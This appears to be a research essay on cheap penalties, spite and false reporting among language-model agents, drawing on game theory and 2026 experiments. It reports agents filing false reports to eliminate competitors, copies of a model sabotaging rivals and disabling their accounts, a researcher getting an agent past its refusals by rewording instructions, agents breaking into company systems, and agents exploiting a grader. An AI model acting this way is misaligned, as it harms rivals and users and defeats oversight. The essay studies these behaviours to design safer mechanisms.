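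This is the clearest theoretical case for cheap signals replacing fines, but it covers only fines that deter defectors. Nobody in the model can punish a cooperator, so spite cannot arise. The model's signals are also always true. If players could advertise punishments they never carried out, they would save the cost of punishing, c, and still frighten the fearful defectors, so bluffing would probably spread until the signal meant nothing. Such a warning also differs from a complaint because it works by reporting a fine that somebody has already imposed.

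### When others know how an agent punishes

Models that allow spite have produced conflicting results. In *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012), a donor decides whether to help a recipient, who then decides whether to punish the donor. Recipients follow one of four strategies: they punish only donors who refuse to help, only donors who help, all donors, or none. Some donors are opportunists who, if they know a recipient's strategy, help only if the recipient punishes only refusals.

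Let λ be the probability that a donor has this information, and suppose help is worth 4 to the recipient and punishing costs 1. An opportunist who otherwise refuses will help a responsible punisher with probability λ. The rest of the time it refuses, and the recipient pays to punish it. In a large population, punishing refusals is therefore worthwhile if:

4λ − (1 − λ) > 0

This holds when λ is above 0.2. In simulations with 80 players, recipients switched to punishing only refusals soon after λ passed roughly this level, and donors then began to help. With no information, hardly anybody helped. Players who punished helpers remained common because they had almost no helpers to punish, so the habit barely reduced their payoffs. Players who punished everybody died out with or without information.

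Responsible punishment survived even when every target retaliated. If retaliation raised the punisher's loss from 1 to 3, then by the same calculation the required λ would rise from 0.2 to about 0.43.

Spite can still spread if the harm-to-cost ratio is greater than n − 1, where n is the size of the population. The threshold is the same for someone who wants to beat the average of everyone else, because only relative success counts in an evolutionary model. The ratio would have to exceed 79 in a population of 80, but only 3 among four players. Hilbe and Traulsen point out that many laboratory experiments combine small groups, anonymity and cheap punishment, and so may exaggerate how spiteful people are. A developer who ranks a handful of agents against each other and lets them fine one another anonymously at little cost would recreate those conditions.

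Anonymity may also explain some of the more pessimistic theoretical results. In models by Rand and colleagues (2010) and Rand and Nowak (2011), antisocial punishment can prevent cooperation altogether, which Hilbe and Traulsen attribute to the assumption that nobody knows who punishes whom. Knowing who punishes whom may not fully solve the problem, though. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy and found that players can come to coordinate their punishment of free riders, but that antisocial punishers can also coordinate and undermine cooperation.

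Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents had public reputations but didn't learn to punish at a loss, perhaps because of the kind of information those reputations provided. Hilbe and Traulsen's donors know how a recipient punishes, whereas Dasgupta and Musolesi's public score combined punishing and cooperating in one number. When punishment was between partners, agents also couldn't see a partner's score while deciding whether to cooperate, so a reputation for punishing couldn't pressure them into cooperating.

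### When agents recognise their own kind

Other signals show an agent's type. In *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior*, Smead and Forber (2016) modelled players that try to tell whether a partner is of their own type. Conditional helpers give up some of their own payoff to help partners they recognise as similar, while conditionally spiteful players do so to harm partners they recognise as different. The ability to recognise others evolves alongside these strategies.

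Helping erodes players' ability to recognise their own type. Suppose everyone is a conditional helper and each act of help lowers the helper's payoff by 0.2. A player that recognises its own type 90 per cent of the time loses 0.18 per meeting on average, while one that does so 80 per cent of the time loses 0.16. Both receive the same help, so the less accurate player does better. Among spiteful players, the more accurate player does better. If harming another player also lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2, the more accurate player loses 0.02 per meeting by attacking its own type, while the less accurate one loses 0.04. Spite therefore keeps recognition accurate, which lets spiteful players spare one another.

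With perfect recognition, spiteful players spread among players who never harm anyone if the spiteful players' share of the population is above c/(h + c), where h is the harm done and c is the cost of doing it. This threshold is a quarter when the harm is three times the cost, and it approaches zero as the cost does. When recognition could evolve too, pure conditional helpers always died out in the simulations, and purely spiteful players took over in only a small range of cases. The most successful conditional type helped its own kind and harmed outsiders. When helping and harming had equal costs, this type could establish itself only if occasions to harm were more common than occasions to help. Smead and Forber see this as a possible route to cooperation, because harm can maintain the recognition that helpers need, but players of this type cooperate only with each other.

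The two models give different results on whether information restrains spite because they assume different responses to spite. Hilbe and Traulsen's donors can refuse to help a player known for spite, who then loses more from being refused than it gains from harming others. Smead and Forber's players have no record of how a partner treats third parties, and the targets of spite have no special way to respond. A log showing which agents had fined contributors would be closer to the first model, as long as other agents could respond by withholding cooperation. A label showing which developer built each agent could help spiteful agents choose their targets, and would be closer to the second model.

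## What happens when a penalty is cheap to impose but harms its target?

If a platform removes every agent that somebody reports, an agent can get a rival removed by writing one sentence. This penalty takes almost no effort to impose, but its target can lose all of its future reward. A disapproval score takes just as little effort to send, but it doesn't help an agent that wants a rival gone.

An agent can gain from imposing a free penalty even if it has no hostility toward its target. Suppose 16 equally popular marketing agents share 64 votes a round, or four each. If one agent reports another and the platform removes the target, each remaining agent's share rises from 1/16 to 1/15, or about 4.27 votes. With 14 rounds left, the reporting agent gains about 3.7 votes and the target loses 56. When reporting is free, the agent gains these votes even if its report is false. If it had to give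 up one vote for every three the target lost, it would give up about 19 votes to gain 3.7.

Software that acts on every report cannot disregard a false accusation, whereas readers of gossip can, as the more capable models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment mostly did.

### Agents that report their competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what language-model agents do when they can penalize others at no loss to themselves. They built three simulated settings and ran each for up to 15 rounds, with only half of the agents set up to follow the rules.

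| Setting | Agents | Source of reward | What an agent sees of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | Votes from 64 simulated users for the best advertisement | The 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts |
| Chatbots | 16, 32 or 64 | One point for giving a better answer than a random opponent | The last opponent's answer and a leaderboard |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Fish caught in a shared lake | Everyone's last catch |

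The rules came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards, which forbid deceptive claims. Agents could report as many others as they liked in each round. In the first version, the software removed anyone who was reported. Agents saw which agents had been removed, but not who had reported them.

Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned (further trained) some of the rule-breaking agents on examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of these examples involved advertising, fishing or reports, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The rule-abiding agents had the same amount of extra training, but on good advice and secure code.

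The badly trained agents broke the rules more often, despite instructions to follow them. In the marketing and chatbot settings, most of their reports accused agents that had broken no rule, according to a separate language model acting as judge, so the software removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, and the software removed rule-breakers faster than rule-abiding agents. These results held for both a Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

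More bad training led to more abuse. In the marketing setting, models trained on 1,000 examples filed no reports. As training increased from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, the badly trained models filed more false reports and the well-trained ones filed more accurate reports.

Ye and Steinhardt also instructed agents without bad training to win at any cost. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed only slightly more false reports than rule-abiding agents, unless their instructions also hinted at misusing reports. In the fishery, they filed far more false reports than the badly trained agents, and the software removed most of the group within three rounds.

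### Why reports were more accurate in the fishery

Ye and Steinhardt think the badly trained agents were reporting strategically. In the marketing setting, an honest rival takes as many votes as a dishonest one, so an agent gains by removing either. In the fishery, agents that catch too much endanger everyone's future catch.

The fishery's growth formula shows how large this difference can be. Each round, the fish left in the lake increase by:

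growth = 0.3 × fish × (1 − fish / 3,000)

Growth peaks at 225 fish a round, when 1,500 remain. Sixteen agents can therefore each catch about 14 fish a round indefinitely. An agent that takes the maximum of 100 uses nearly half of the 225, so removing it saves about seven times as many fish as removing an agent that takes 14. If all 16 take 100, the fishery collapses in the second round of fishing.

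A simpler explanation, though, is that agents in the fishery can easily see whom to accuse because everyone's catch is public, while marketing agents see only the most popular posts. Rule-breaking was also more common in the fishery than in marketing, so a report against a random agent would be false less often there. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt sampled, their judge found violations by 31 per cent of marketing agents, 56 per cent of chatbots and 55 per cent of fishing agents. Chatbots broke the rules about as often as fishing agents, so this difference can't explain the false reports among chatbots. Hiding the catches would test whether the agents were being strategic or just had better information.

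The strategic explanation fits the chatbot setting less well than Ye and Steinhardt suggest. Each chatbot faces one opponent a round no matter how many remain, so removing an average rival doesn't improve its chance of winning. Removing one of 16 equal chatbots lowers each survivor's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.47 points a round, because one of the remaining 15 has to sit out. A false report raises the reporter's expected reward only if the target is stronger than most.

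The chatbots' instructions may also have encouraged false reports. Because early versions produced few reports, Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to think about both improving their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. The rule-abiding chatbots got the same reminder and filed a smaller share of false reports, so the reminder can't fully explain them. But it may have suggested to the other chatbots that reporting was a way to win.

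### Checking reports and scoring reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared the original mechanism, which they call Naive, with four alternatives. In the simplest, Checked, a small language model reads the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of visible actions. The software removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. An agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without losing anything.

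Backfire adds a penalty for failed reports: if the checker rejects a report, the software removes the reporter. In the market of 16 equal agents, a successful report raises the reporter's reward by a fifteenth, while a rejected one costs it everything. If the checker accepts a report with probability q, an agent that cares only about its own reward should file it when:

q / 15 > 1 − q

This requires q to be above 15/16, or about 94 per cent. Most false reports would fail that test, but so would many accurate ones, because a small checker makes mistakes. Backfire could therefore discourage self-interested agents from reporting real violations, and it removes honest agents after a single error.

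The next mechanism, RepVote, keeps a reliability score for each agent:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When it reports someone, the software adds its reliability to the target's suspicion score and calls the checker only when that score reaches 2/3, so a new agent's report is enough on its own to trigger a check. If the checker rejects the report, the agent's reliability falls to 1/2, and its next report leads to a check only if other reports add to the target's score. Agents that keep filing false reports lose influence, and the platform spends less on checking their claims.

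An agent can get around this by mixing valid and false reports. Two valid reports for every false one keep its reliability at 2/3. EscRepVote makes this harder by counting the first false report as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on. One false report lowers a new agent's reliability to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. The table shows how many valid reports an agent needs to get back to 2/3.

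| False reports | RepVote | Each false report counts as three | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under RepVote without ending up below 2/3, but only nine under EscRepVote.

In small groups, escalation also makes it hard for honest agents to recover from a mistake. After one mistake, an agent needs six valid reports to recover, but in a group of 16 with eight rule-breakers, no agent can file more than eight, because each valid report removes its target. Until the agent recovers, its report triggers a check only if others report the same target, though two agents at 1/3 are enough.

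### How well the repairs worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the share of rule-breakers it removed with the share of rule-abiding agents it removed. Removing agents at random scores 1, and always removing rule-breakers at twice the rate of rule-abiding agents scores 2. They tested 12 combinations of setting and type of rule-breaker. The table gives each mechanism's score with badly trained agents and its lowest score across all 12 combinations.

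| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in 8 of them it needed less checking than Checked. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism removed half as many rule-abiding agents as Naive at the same rate of correct removals.

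Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to misuse reports, scoring 6.83 among chatbots. Those agents filed so many false reports that they got themselves removed. But Backfire did worse than chance with badly trained chatbots. A designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

The scores don't measure how many rule-breakers remain. A mechanism that removes 10 per cent of rule-breakers and 2 per cent of other agents scores about 5, while one that removes 90 and 30 per cent scores about 3. The scores also vary a lot between runs. In the marketing setting, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 in a test with four runs at the same settings. That difference is larger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in the marketing setting.

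A stronger model agreed with the judge about 81 to 89 per cent of agents, but it found violations by 13 per cent of the agents the judge had cleared in marketing, 28 per cent of the cleared chatbots and 37 per cent of those cleared in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt therefore call their violation rates conservative. These missed violations would also make false reports look more common than they were, because some of the accused agents had broken a rule. The users who voted on posts and answers were also language models, and real people might reward honest and dishonest agents differently.

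The experiment shows little about deterrence, which is perhaps its most important limit. The instructions warned agents only that a report could get its target banned, and agents never learned whether the checker had accepted their reports. Reliability scores helped the software ignore bad reporters, but the agents had no clear reason to stop filing false reports. Agents that knew about the scores might behave better, or they might file easy, accurate reports to raise their scores before filing a false one.

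The mathematical analysis of mixed reports also assumes a single agent whose share of false reports is fixed. *MiniRep* (2026) studies whether reputation still works when language-model agents adapt or coordinate, though in debates between models. Its method limits the influence of groups of agents that run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an example of why this could matter, in which 18 of 30 agents running on one model independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. If copies are this similar, five that report the same target are closer to one witness than to five, but EscRepVote would add up their reliability scores as if they were independent. An owner could also replace a low-scoring agent with a new one, which would start with a score of 2/3.

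Another option is a smaller penalty, such as a temporary suspension, which Ye and Steinhardt suggest for future work. In the market of 16, a three-round suspension would take 12 votes from the target and give the reporter 0.8. A false report would then do less damage, but an agent would still gain by filing one as long as reporting is free.

### Spite or self-interest?

Some of the badly trained marketing agents gave competition as the reason for their false reports. One reported a seller of a similar product, explaining that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A report meant to remove a rival and gain votes is self-interested, not spiteful. Revenge is also an unlikely motive, because agents didn't know who had reported whom.

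The number of competitors made no clear difference to how often agents filed false reports. A successful report raises the reporter's reward by a fifteenth among 16 equal marketing agents, but only by a sixty-third among 64. If filing a report used a lot of an agent's resources, we would expect self-interested agents to file fewer in the larger group. Because filing uses none, any gain is enough reason to file.

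For the same reason, an agent that puts any value on a rival's loss will penalize that rival if it loses nothing by it, so the penalty can't show how spiteful the agent is. An experimenter could instead give agents a reward that doesn't depend on how many others remain. If they still filed false reports, self-interest would be a poor explanation, and charging a small fee per report would show how much they were willing to give up to harm a rival.

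All the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment could also send private messages for free. The badly trained agents could have used these to complain to a rival, but they still filed false reports. Every version of the experiment allowed messages, so we can't tell whether there would have been more false reports without messaging. A few badly trained agents used messages to threaten competitors or to ask others to report someone. Free messages can therefore help agents organise free penalties as well as replace them.

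In a more hopeful example, an Anthropic experiment had three copies of a Claude model each convert the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Each could lock the others out with a few commands. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs.

This sabotage served each agent's assignment, so it doesn't show spite. Some agents later worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, and many of them then removed their malicious code, apologised in shared files and agreed a truce. An agent that wanted its rivals to lose would have had no reason to do this. The pattern resembles Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis's finding that people retaliate because they attribute bad motives to whoever punished them.

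Newer models reached a truce more often. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in one, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Messages seem to have helped stop the penalties, though Anthropic didn't test agents that had no way to leave them. Messages did not always prevent penalties, and in some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

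### Reports and criticism among deployed agents

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it doesn't describe the original case. There seems to be no first-hand account of deployed agents filing false reports on their own initiative to get rid of rivals.

In the closest documented case, a person directed the attack. Shapira et al. describe how a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent on their live chat server, to adopt rules that the researcher could secretly edit. The researcher then added a "security test day" on which Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash at first refused about half of such instructions, but eventually followed all of them after the researcher reworded them. It sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, and removed several people from the server because the researcher had added them to a list of banned members.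 Ash did not need to be hostile to do this, and a spiteful owner could use an agent in the same way.

Agents on the same server also criticised each other without being asked. After one agent, Mira, moved a file for a researcher who was not its owner, another agent, Doug, warned that the request was an attempt at manipulation. Mira agreed and promised to refuse such requests in future. But Shapira et al. found no record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so the criticism may not have changed its later behaviour.

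On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, any agent can downvote another's post without losing anything. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents almost never do, and it found no evidence that they enforce community norms. *MoltNet* found that they do enforce norms by objecting in words, even in other communities, but that they tend to disengage from a conflict instead of escalating it. Neither study suggests that agents often penalize one another. That may be because downvotes achieve so little on Moltbook, and we can infer little from it about how the same agents would use a report that could remove a competitor.

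Agents may also fail to report serious misconduct. During security tests in 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that there is no evidence any of them tried to report or stop the others.

In an experiment by Google DeepMind, agents were much more willing to object. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how 100 agents were competing to solve 71 mathematical problems when one found a way to trick the grading software. Nine agents exploited the flaw from the start and five more joined them after hesitating, while 24 refused and tried to expose the cheating. They warned other agents, demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats and proposed repairs. One stopped working in protest, giving up its own chance of credit without harming the cheats.

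These complaints were accurate, but they also served the agents' interests, because every problem a cheat "solved" was no longer available to anyone else. Nobody monitored the complaints channel, and the agents could not penalise one another. Within 27 minutes, the cheats had used up all 34 remaining problems.
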